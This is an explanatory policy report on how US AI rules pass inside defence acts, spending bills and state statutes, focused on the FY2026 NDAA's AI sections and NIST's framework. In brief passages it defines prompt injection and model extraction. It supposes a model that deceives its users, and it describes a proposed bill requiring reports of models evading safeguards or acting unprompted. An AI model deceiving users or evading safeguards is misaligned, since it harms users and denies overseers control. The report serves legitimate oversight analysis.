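# How AI safety rules become law inside defence, budget, privacy, product and employment legislation

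## What is a legislative vehicle, and why do AI rules travel in bills about other things?

A legislative vehicle is a bill that carries a provision into law, whatever the bill's main subject. Legislators who want a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) can try to pass a dedicated AI act, a law whose main subject is AI. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53, which covers companies that train the most capable AI models, in 2025. Legislators can also put the rule into a bill on another subject that is likely to pass anyway, such as the yearly defence bill or a state budget, or add a few lines about AI to an existing statute on employment or privacy.

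Much of the AI legislation passed by the US Congress has been part of bills on other subjects. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending or defence acts, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress. None of these laws gave an agency broad authority to regulate AI.

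### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee can hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting in which members amend the text. It can also do nothing, which is the usual outcome. If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber may vote on it. The other chamber then has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills that don't get through this process within a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

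Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an article by the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson. The Senate stops many of the rest. To bring a bill to a vote there, leaders need either the consent of every senator or 60 votes to end debate. Using the debate rules to block a vote is called a filibuster, and ending one in a closely divided Senate takes votes from both parties.

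Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed bills through the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023. More than 700 House-passed bills reached the Senate in each Congress, and between 56% and 61% of them died in committee without any action. About 550 of the Senate's own bills got past the committee stage in each Congress, and these did better. Of these, 49% died in the Senate in 2017–2019 and 37% in 2021–2023. The improvement came from senators adding their text to larger packages, since the share of bills sent to the House stayed at about 45%. The number of these Senate bills that became law inside another law rose from 36 to 102.

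A further difficulty is that AI falls under many committees at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate's bipartisan AI working group of 2023–2024 set out to complement the committee system for this reason. The group held nine forums with outside experts and published a roadmap in May 2024, but the roadmap had no legal force, and each committee still had to move its own bills.

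### Must-pass bills and what attaches to them

A must-pass bill is one that legislators feel bound to enact on schedule. Bills that fund the government are the clearest example. Congress is supposed to pass twelve of them a year, each for a different group of agencies, and if it fails to provide money, non-essential services shut down. It often bundles several or all twelve into one package, called an omnibus. Reynolds and Hanson (2023) point out in *Just How Unorthodox?* that members have two reasons to vote for such a package: it includes something that nearly every member wants, and those who let it fail may be blamed for a shutdown.

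These funding bills are appropriations. Congress sets an agency's policy and spending ceilings in a separate step called authorisation. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) does this each year for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The Pentagon would not close if Congress missed a year, but Congress has passed the act annually for more than six decades and treats it as an obligation. A congressional aide whom Reynolds and Hanson interviewed called it "arguably the only remaining must pass annual authorizing bill".

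An AI provision in an authorisation act can create an office or a duty that lasts for years, but it does not automatically come with funding. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, for example, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI but gives it no staff or budget of its own (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). An appropriations act controls the money directly, so an agency can hardly ignore its conditions, but those conditions normally expire with the fiscal year.

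A rider is a provision in a bill on a different subject. Some writers use the word only for a clause in a spending bill that bars an agency from using its funds for some purpose. The Center for Effective Government's *Policy Riders* uses it that way and contrasts riders with earmarks, which direct money to a particular project or place. Its example is a rider that kept the District of Columbia from spending its own budget on abortion. Such a clause changes policy without amending the law that set it.

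Reynolds and Hanson conducted ten interviews in the spring of 2019, mostly with congressional staff, to learn how other legislation gets into an omnibus. The process they describe is private but has rules. A member asks the party leaders to include a bill. The committee responsible for the subject reviews the text and has to clear it. Both parties' senior members on that committee, in both chambers, also have to agree, which staff call a "Four Corners" agreement. Leaders then judge whether the addition helps or hurts the package's chance of getting 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature. Preparing long in advance matters a lot, and one Senate aide told them, "If you're showing up the day before…, you're too late."

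Retired coal miners were about to lose their health insurance at the end of 2016. The sponsors of a bill on that insurance had no confidence that it could pass in time on its own, so they put it into the 2017 spending package, alongside a land exchange in Alaska and eleven of the twelve regular funding bills.

Any of the four corners can block an addition, so the process favours text that nobody strongly opposes, though each side usually gets a few partisan items in return for its agreement. For AI provisions, this likely makes a request for a study, which loses a package few votes, easier to include than a duty on private companies, which can lose it many.

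### Two limits: reconciliation and single-subject rules

Budget reconciliation is a way around the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Congress first adopts a budget plan that instructs committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to a fixed time, so nobody can filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator can object to a provision that leaves federal spending and revenue unchanged, or whose budget effect is only incidental to a policy aim. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A requirement that AI companies test their models would very probably be removed this way. Drafters who want AI policy in a reconciliation bill therefore tie it to money, for instance by making compliance a condition of a grant.

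Congress has no general rule against mixing subjects in one bill, but most US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject. Courts often read "subject" broadly, though in 2000 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck out a rule on construction workers' wages because the legislature had put it in a large tax bill. The budget is a partial exception in many states, since almost any policy that affects state spending can count as part of it. New York's constitution applies the single-subject rule only to private and local bills, so the state's yearly budget can include nearly any kind of policy. Where the rule is strict, a legislator who wants to put an AI rule in an employment bill has to write it as a rule about employment.

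### How ordinary the practice is

Research on Congress suggests that passing a rule inside a bill about something else, such as an AI rule in a defence act, is a routine way to legislate. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) gave the name "hitchhikers" to bills that become law as provisions of other bills, and tried to count them.

Their method resembles plagiarism detection. In earlier work they had compared every section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, with every section of the bills that failed in the same Congress. The bill that became that law began as seven pages on mortgage help for military personnel and grew to about 900 pages. They found hundreds of matches, some with Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the act. For the hitchhiker study they looked only for complete bills that reappeared inside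 a law. The data came from a collection of bills introduced in Congress between 1993 and 2016, which Denny (2019) describes in *Three Essays on Legislative Text Analysis*.

About half of all the bills that became law were "hitchhikers", meaning that they passed inside other bills. Counting them doubled the number of members credited with getting at least one bill into law, and the added members were more likely to be in the minority party and to hold no leadership post. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. This is partly because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a senator's revenue proposal can only pass inside a House bill.

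The figure of one half probably understates borrowing in general, because the study left out bills that Congress copied only in part and bills from earlier Congresses. Text matching can also miss where a provision came from. Two bills that share wording may both have taken it from the same outside draft, and a provision that first appears in the final text matches nothing. Jeremy Gelman, whose study Lewis (2025) summarises in *Governments Are Instituted*, traced the ideas in seven landmark laws and found that about 15% entered at the very end, with no identifiable sponsor. Reynolds and Hanson found fewer such cases. They identified 235 non-spending measures in omnibus laws from 2007 to 2016, and for 94% of these measures a member had already introduced a related bill. But the measures had received less scrutiny through hearings, markups and committee reports than major laws had.

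In later counts, the practice is also common and appears to be growing. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, searched 30 years of laws for embedded bills and found that such bills have become much more frequent. Volden said in UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* that more than 200 bills became law on their own in the Congress of 2023–2025, and another 200 did so inside larger packages.

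The defence act for fiscal year 2024 was the 118th Congress's most common legislative vehicle, according to *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025). Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills, none of which became law separately, but at least 11 passed inside other laws. None of Senator Joni Ernst's 69 bills passed alone, but four passed inside other laws, including the AI ACCORD Act of 2024. AI provisions become law inside defence and spending acts in the same way as provisions on ports, pensions or public land.

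### Three routes for an AI rule

The hitchhiker research covers whole bills that are inserted into other bills. A count of these would miss some of the ways AI rules become law, and it helps to distinguish three routes.

A legislature can place a new AI provision in an unrelated bill. For example, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 as part of a package that funded the government for 2021. The act created an AI centre within the General Services Administration, the agency that handles federal property and purchasing. It also required the White House budget office to send agencies guidance on AI, including ways to find and reduce discriminatory effects.

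A legislature can instead amend an existing statute to mention AI. Illinois did this in 2024 with its Human Rights Act, which already banned discrimination at work. Since January 2026 the act has expressly forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it has required them to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. The amendment relies on the state's existing definitions, procedures and enforcement agency.

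Sometimes the legislature doesn't need to act, because a general law already covers AI without naming it. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, whatever technology a company uses. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, relied on it in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the company from using such systems for security purposes for five years. The Congressional Research Service lists this kind of enforcement under existing powers among the main US efforts to regulate AI.

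The routes can overlap, since a budget bill may amend an old statute. They differ in how well they suit new technology. A general law has no definition of AI that can go out of date, but companies may not know how it applies to them until an agency or a court decides a case.

### Two tests for any AI provision

The route a provision takes into law gives little idea, on its own, of how much the provision matters. That depends on whom the text binds and what it requires them to do.

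Many provisions bind only a government body. For example, section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, which creates a steering committee, applies only to the Pentagon. Other provisions bind contractors. Section 1513 of the same act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and apply it, through its purchasing rules or in some similar way, to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. It places no duties on an AI company with no defence business. Few provisions bind companies in general, and those that do may bind the users of AI instead of its makers. The Illinois amendment applies to employers that screen applicants with a model, but it may place no duty on the developer that trained the model.

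The other test is whether the provision imposes a duty or only asks for a study or a plan. The word "shall" doesn't settle this, because Congress uses it in both cases. The steering committee must meet at least once every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 that includes a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI. These are legal obligations, but officials can meet them without changing how the Pentagon tests or uses any system. The Illinois act, by contrast, makes certain conduct unlawful from a fixed date. Section 1513 falls between the two, because it imposes a duty on contractors only once the Pentagon has written a framework and applied it to them.

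A duty also needs someone who can enforce it. A Congressional Research Service guide, *Understanding Federal Legislation*, warns that a ban may not stop the conduct it prohibits if the bill provides no way to enforce it. Workers in Illinois can take a complaint to the state's human rights department. If the Pentagon neglects its steering committee, enforcement falls mostly to Congress, whose members can write letters, demand briefings and call hearings. Basumallik and colleagues argue that even one or two members who keep asking could make a difference. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary to request a briefing within 60 days.

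## How much US federal AI law came through the defence bill?

About three quarters of the separate AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came through the defence bill. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counted 147 AI-related texts enacted in that period, 111 of which were parts of NDAAs. The other 36 came from 19 laws, some mainly about AI and others about subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University.

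This count weights every provision equally, regardless of its size or force, and the total depends heavily on the unit the Observatory chose.

### How the Observatory counts

AGORA counts "documents", each of which is either a whole law or one AI-related part of a longer law. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, staff split any law that mixes AI with other subjects into sections, subsections or larger blocks, and the NDAA is their typical example. The five defence acts that became law in the period contributed about 22 documents each on average, and the other 19 laws about two each. The defence acts make up only 5 of the 24 laws. The choice of unit probably explains most of the gap between the Observatory's figure and the Congressional Research Service's lower figure of nearly half.

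The documents also vary greatly in size. AGORA has a single record, *National AI Initiative Act*, for a whole division of the 2021 defence act with more than a dozen sections. The Observatory's list for the 2025 act has 23 entries, including an entire subtitle on AI and section 1007, which only encourages the use of AI in the Pentagon's financial audits. Splitting everything section by section would raise the total and change the defence share.

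AGORA leaves out laws of general application, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Federal Trade Commission Act, even though both can apply to AI. It also leaves out budget lines for AI programmes and passing mentions of AI in findings. But it includes provisions on machine autonomy that never use the words "artificial intelligence". Defence acts contain many of these, on subjects such as unmanned underwater vehicles, so a narrower definition of AI would probably reduce the defence acts' share.

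To classify a document, one person reads the parts with legal effect and decides which of 77 tags apply, such as "evaluation" or "bias". A second person checks the result, and the two settle any disagreement. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues tested this procedure in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* by giving the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of readers. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.83 overall, but scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. The broad pattern is therefore likely to be sound, but a small difference between two tags may mean little. The test did not cover the earlier decision, made by one person, on whether a text belongs in the archive.

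### Mostly studies, support and meetings

The Observatory found that most of the 147 documents commission studies, support AI research or training, order evaluations, bring officials and companies together, or require someone to write a further policy. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. Pilot projects and new institutions are also uncommon.

Examples show what the provisions contain better than the tags do. One provision in the 2021 act allows grants for teaching school students in a military training programme a list of subjects that includes AI. Another requires the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels and satellite tracking, and to report to Congress every two years on how they affect its missions. AGORA classes this as an impact assessment, so the "evaluation" tag can apply to provisions that are far from safety tests of AI models.

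Documents that deal with features that make AI risky, such as weak security or unreliability, are about twice as common as documents that deal with the resulting harm. Security is the most common of these features, as one would expect in defence legislation, and more than half of the documents on security are about cybersecurity. More documents promote or organise the use of AI than mention any risk or harm.

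*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set from the same archive, 684 federal documents with activity up to January 2026, including proposals as well as enacted law. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. For nearly every kind, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described explicit measures against it, and most gave it no more than a few sentences. This may be partly because long laws were split up, and a short section of a defence act has little room for detail. Defence and public administration received much more attention than finance or health care, two sectors that experts in a separate survey had rated as highly vulnerable.

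### The defence acts for 2019 to 2025

President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal year 2019 on 13 August 2018. Section 238 required the defence secretary to write a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's AI work. The think tank CNAS took the act as evidence that the United States was developing a fuller AI strategy, with some awareness of the ethical questions (*New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI*, 2018). Another provision created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president. According to the American Institute of Physics, Representative Elise Stefanik was the key lawmaker behind the commission.

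Section 238 also contained a legal definition of AI. Congress had little agreement to draw on, because almost all academic studies acknowledged that no commonly accepted definition existed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted. The section gets around this by listing five descriptions. AI includes any of the following:

- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learns from data
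- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a robot that pursues goals.

Dalton argues in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that this breadth had advantages for the Pentagon. The official in charge could oversee every sort of AI project, and new techniques would likely fit at least one description. But the list may also include ordinary automation and simple statistical models, and it gives no threshold for "significant" oversight. This vagueness does little damage in a section that orders a plan, but it would matter much more in a prohibition, because the definition would then determine who had broken the law.

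Congress limited the definition to "this section", but later laws adopted it by reference, so it now applies well outside the Pentagon. The 2026 act's ban on certain Chinese AI in Pentagon systems relies on existing federal definitions, according to the Observatory's summary.

The defence act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress passed over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, went far beyond defence. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, called it a "massive step forward" for policy outside national security. One division, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, is now a chapter of federal commerce law, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It requires the president to run an initiative on AI research, education and "trustworthy" systems. A White House office supports the initiative, and an interagency committee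 must write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years. The act also created an advisory committee of outside experts, whose subjects include legal responsibility for AI systems and progress toward artificial general intelligence. None of these bodies has power over private companies. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031 under a sunset clause.

The same act introduced a second definition of AI. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans have set. Federal law has had two definitions of AI since then, and both came from defence acts.

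The defence act for fiscal year 2023 has more AI documents in AGORA than any other, by the Observatory's count. Many are minor. Section 6742, for instance, gave the director of national intelligence a year to draft a "potential policy" on AI tools that people can use without writing code. The Advancing American AI Act, which Senator Gary Peters had introduced as a separate bill in 2021, became law in the same package and is more substantial. With some exceptions, it requires federal agencies to keep and publish inventories of how they use AI. Like most of the material in the defence acts, it governs the government's own use of AI.

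The fiscal year 2024 provisions were narrower. They included a programme to reward people who find flaws in large AI models the Pentagon might use, and a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. They also set up a council of Pentagon officials to oversee the department's use of AI. Axios described the provisions as the only new AI policies Congress passed that year.

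In 2024 the Senate's bipartisan AI working group wanted comprehensive AI legislation. Senators who shared that aim increasingly saw the NDAA as the most likely way to pass it, according to *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer worked on an AI package for a must-pass bill, but Axios reported that they reached no deal. A bill to authorise the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data, was also left out of the final act. Sokler and colleagues concluded that the act's AI provisions did not substantially regulate the use of AI. The provisions mostly directed defence agencies to try out AI.

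Two of the provisions that passed concern the security of advanced models. Under section 225, members of the council from the previous year's act must now identify AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and develop strategies to prevent that. Section 6504 required the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to establish an AI Security Center within 90 days. The agency had announced such a centre in 2023, and section 6504 gave it a basis in statute, so a later director cannot simply close it. The centre writes guidance on attacks against AI systems and promotes secure use of AI among defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. Neither section imposes a duty on the companies that build the models.

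The Observatory has since counted 37 AI-related sections in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, in addition to the earlier 147. The rise from 23 to 37 does not necessarily mean that Congress wrote more about AI, because the list for 2025 counted a whole subtitle as one entry.

### How a voluntary framework entered state law

A count of documents would miss the effects of one provision of the 2021 act. In it, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Under the text in the U.S. Code, the framework had to contain methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, along with common definitions of terms such as robustness and explainability.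 It could not require anyone to use a particular product. Congress also authorised spending of up to $64 million on NIST's AI work under the section in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025.

Congress placed the provision in NIST's founding statute, so the AI initiative's 2031 end date does not apply to it. A 2022 law on semiconductors and research added testbeds for AI systems to the same section. H.R. 8516, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would amend the 2021 defence act to establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST by statute.

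NIST published the framework in January 2023. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations choose how much of it to follow, and Federal News Network described it at the time as not specific to any industry. State legislatures then began to refer to it, and each gave it a different legal weight.

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 went furthest, covering systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Companies using these systems would have had to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or a comparable framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company could also have used such a programme in its defence, to show that it had taken the "reasonable care" the act required.

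None of this took effect. The governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the act had passed, and the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law has no duty of reasonable care and does not require a risk management programme. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it also drops the defences for companies that follow a recognised framework. Companies will mainly have to notify people about automated decisions and offer human review after an adverse one. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

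Two state laws that name NIST's work remain. Texas's HB 149, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, bans AI systems intended for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. It does not require anyone to adopt a framework. But a company that the state accuses of a violation escapes liability if it substantially complied with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI framework, or with another recognised framework, according to Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*. The clause is part of a list of ways in which a defendant might discover its own violation, so a court could read the protection more narrowly. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order on AI that it lists as rescinded in January 2025, but the profile still has its legal role in Texas.

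Montana's law, also from 2025, applies to AI that controls critical infrastructure. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of NIST's framework. An operator could presumably consider the guidance and then depart from it. The policy is due only after the system is in use. The original bill also required operators to be able to switch the AI off and return control to humans within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Texas and Montana legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so neither has had one since these laws passed.

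California's and New York's laws on frontier models require developers to disclose how they use outside standards, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, but the laws don't name NIST. Bills in other states would tie legal compliance more closely to such standards. One in Washington would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001.

Fryc also argues that the framework can matter in states with no AI law. In negligence cases, courts have to decide how careful the defendant should have been, and they often accept industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence. A company that ignored NIST's framework might then find it harder to show that it acted reasonably. But the two negligence decisions Fryc quotes on this point date from 2000 and 2012, long before the framework existed. They show how courts treat voluntary guidelines in general,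 and it is still uncertain how much weight judges will give this one.

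## What does the 2026 defence act require, and of whom?

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). The House had passed the final text by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). According to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), the act is 1,259 pages long, with one title on AI and other new technologies and more AI provisions elsewhere.

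Many of these provisions push the Pentagon to use AI more, for example to maintain vehicles or monitor supply chains. A smaller group governs how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies choose, test and protect AI, and most of its duties fall on officials. The act applies to companies mainly if they have a defence contract or invest in certain foreign technology.

### Planning for AI beyond today's systems

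Section 1535 required the defence secretary to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair the committee. Its members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

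The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must also forecast how such systems could develop, assess what US adversaries might do with them and analyse how they would affect military commanders. The committee has to set out safeguards that keep humans involved in decisions, although only "to the extent practical", and consider whether humans could override an AI system.

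Congress did not define AGI, although Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee can therefore choose its own definition, and a demanding one would let it put off much of the work. The phrase about systems more advanced than any existing ones is also awkward, because a system stops fitting that description once someone builds it. Congress presumably meant systems more advanced than those of late 2025, but the text gives no date.

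In November 2026 the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts think it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The act's definitions still refer to artificial intelligence, so the new term doesn't change what any section covers.

Basumallik and colleagues estimate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its January 2027 report is due. The committee then continues until 31 December 2027 with nothing more to deliver. They think it could lead the Pentagon to plan for AGI when it otherwise might not. They also expect its busy members to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates with less authority.

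The deputy secretary must submit the report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary, and publish the unclassified part. This makes the committee easier to check than most.

### Assessing the models already in use

Section 1533 deals with AI that the Pentagon has now. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the defence secretary to form a team from across the department, led by the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules on documenting how developers built a model. The framework must also cover compliance with ethical principles, but the section doesn't specify which ones. The team can let the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments, and it must write guidelines for evaluating models that the Pentagon is considering.

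The framework is due by 1 June 2027. The secretary then has until 1 January 2028, just over two years after the act became law, to assess every "major" AI system with it. A system is major only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is part of an information system, or materially affects one, whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it in a year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or ordinary functions such as personnel management.

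Nearly any system in use supports either operations or office work, so the tests that matter are potential harm and the number of users. An AI tool connected to the payroll system and used by 600 clerks would probably be major. A tool that 40 analysts use to pick out targets would not be, however much damage an error could do, because the test is how many people use a system, not how many it affects.

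The definition also excludes any system that the Pentagon uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operational use. Section 1533 doesn't require an assessment before deployment, so a new system could be in use for some time before anyone applies the framework to it.

Basumallik and colleagues object that these limits could exclude the Pentagon's most advanced and riskiest work, because some of its most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. The case for a cut-off is that the department has a lot of AI to assess. It had reported 378 separate uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The section doesn't entirely exclude smaller systems, since the team has to develop its framework for the models "currently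 used" by the department, but the secretary has no duty to apply the framework to smaller systems.

Congress set no pass mark, which Basumallik and colleagues find understandable because a figure in a statute can quickly become outdated and is hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk", which will make it hard for Congress to judge the team's progress. Section 1533 also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so the secretary could find that a system performs poorly, report the assessment complete and keep using the system without breaking this section.

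The team ends on 31 December 2030. By June of that year the secretary must choose a part of the department to take over its duties. Congress then receives yearly reports on the successor's work for three years.

### Security policy and the intelligence agencies

Section 1512 required the defence secretary to develop and put into effect a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats the policy must address, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it repeatedly. The secretary also had to review the department's practices and report to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover staff's unauthorised use of AI, including models from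 foreign countries of concern.

The act uses both federal definitions of AI. Section 1512 uses the one from the 2021 defence act, while sections 1533 and 1535 use the one from 2019. This will make no difference for most systems, but an older automated system could count as AI under one section and not under another.

Other provisions apply to the intelligence agencies. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Kraus adds that the work goes to the AI Security Center, which the previous year's act put into statute. The guidance could help frontier developers worried about spies, but they can presumably decline to follow it.

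Section 6602 is mostly about sharing AI among the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), the agencies' chief information officer has until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse. The agencies must then promote the sharing of code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it can do. The section also requires the head of each agency to track how well its AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. It sets no method or deadline for this tracking and does not require agencies to publish the results. Section 6603 comes closer to a testing rule, because it directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI. It also deals with the use of publicly available models on classified systems.

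Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting operational systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534*, 2025). The task force's duties include speeding up security approvals for sandboxes where possible. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its review policy for autonomous weapons.

### Security standards as contract terms

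Section 1513 requires a security framework for the Pentagon's AI contractors, and it is the main way the act could change what AI companies do. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it "an important first".

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the contract rules cover the system the Pentagon acquires and what went into it, including source code, model weights, training data, training methods and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems. Its strictest level must offer protection similar to that of the government's national security systems, such as those that handle classified information.

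The Pentagon's security standard could also affect commercial models. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else would have to protect that model's weights to this standard. It might well protect the commercial version the same way, because a thief could otherwise steal the same weights from a less secure copy.

The framework covers theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain flaws, but it doesn't limit how a model behaves. A model that deceived its users could meet every requirement if nobody could steal it or tamper with it.

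Section 1513 also sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the secretary had to give the defence committees a status update. Another clause requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of stricter security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Companies can therefore cite the statute when they argue that a requirement would delay them.

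Once the terms are in contracts, the government has a tested way to enforce them. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 under the Justice Department's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative. The department pursued companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in defence contracts without doing enough to comply. Freshfields expects a similar pattern with AI.

In October 2026, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed more specific duties in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would mainly cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report the theft of model weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious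 vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The bill, which is still a proposal, would cover subjects that section 1513 omits, such as a model's attempts to evade safeguards and actions it takes without a prompt. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, so at least those companies could be large enough to qualify.

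### The DeepSeek ban

Section 1532 bars AI from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer. It also bars AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20%. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the secretary had to remove this AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices within 30 days, by 17 January 2026. From the same date, contractors may not use it to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can still use it for other customers' work.

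For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, section 1532 required the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance against their AI, and only where the secretary decides that it poses a risk to national security. If the secretary issues the guidance, contractors must stop using that AI on Pentagon work too. So the statute alone doesn't ban a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the ban too broadly, as covering AI from the four countries in general, and the Congressional Research Service describes it in similar terms.

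DeepSeek has published the weights of its models, so anyone can download and retrain them. If an American company did so and sold the result to the Pentagon, it would also be unclear whether DeepSeek had "developed" that model. The ban covers "successor" AI, but the section doesn't specify how much a company has to change a model before it becomes a different one.

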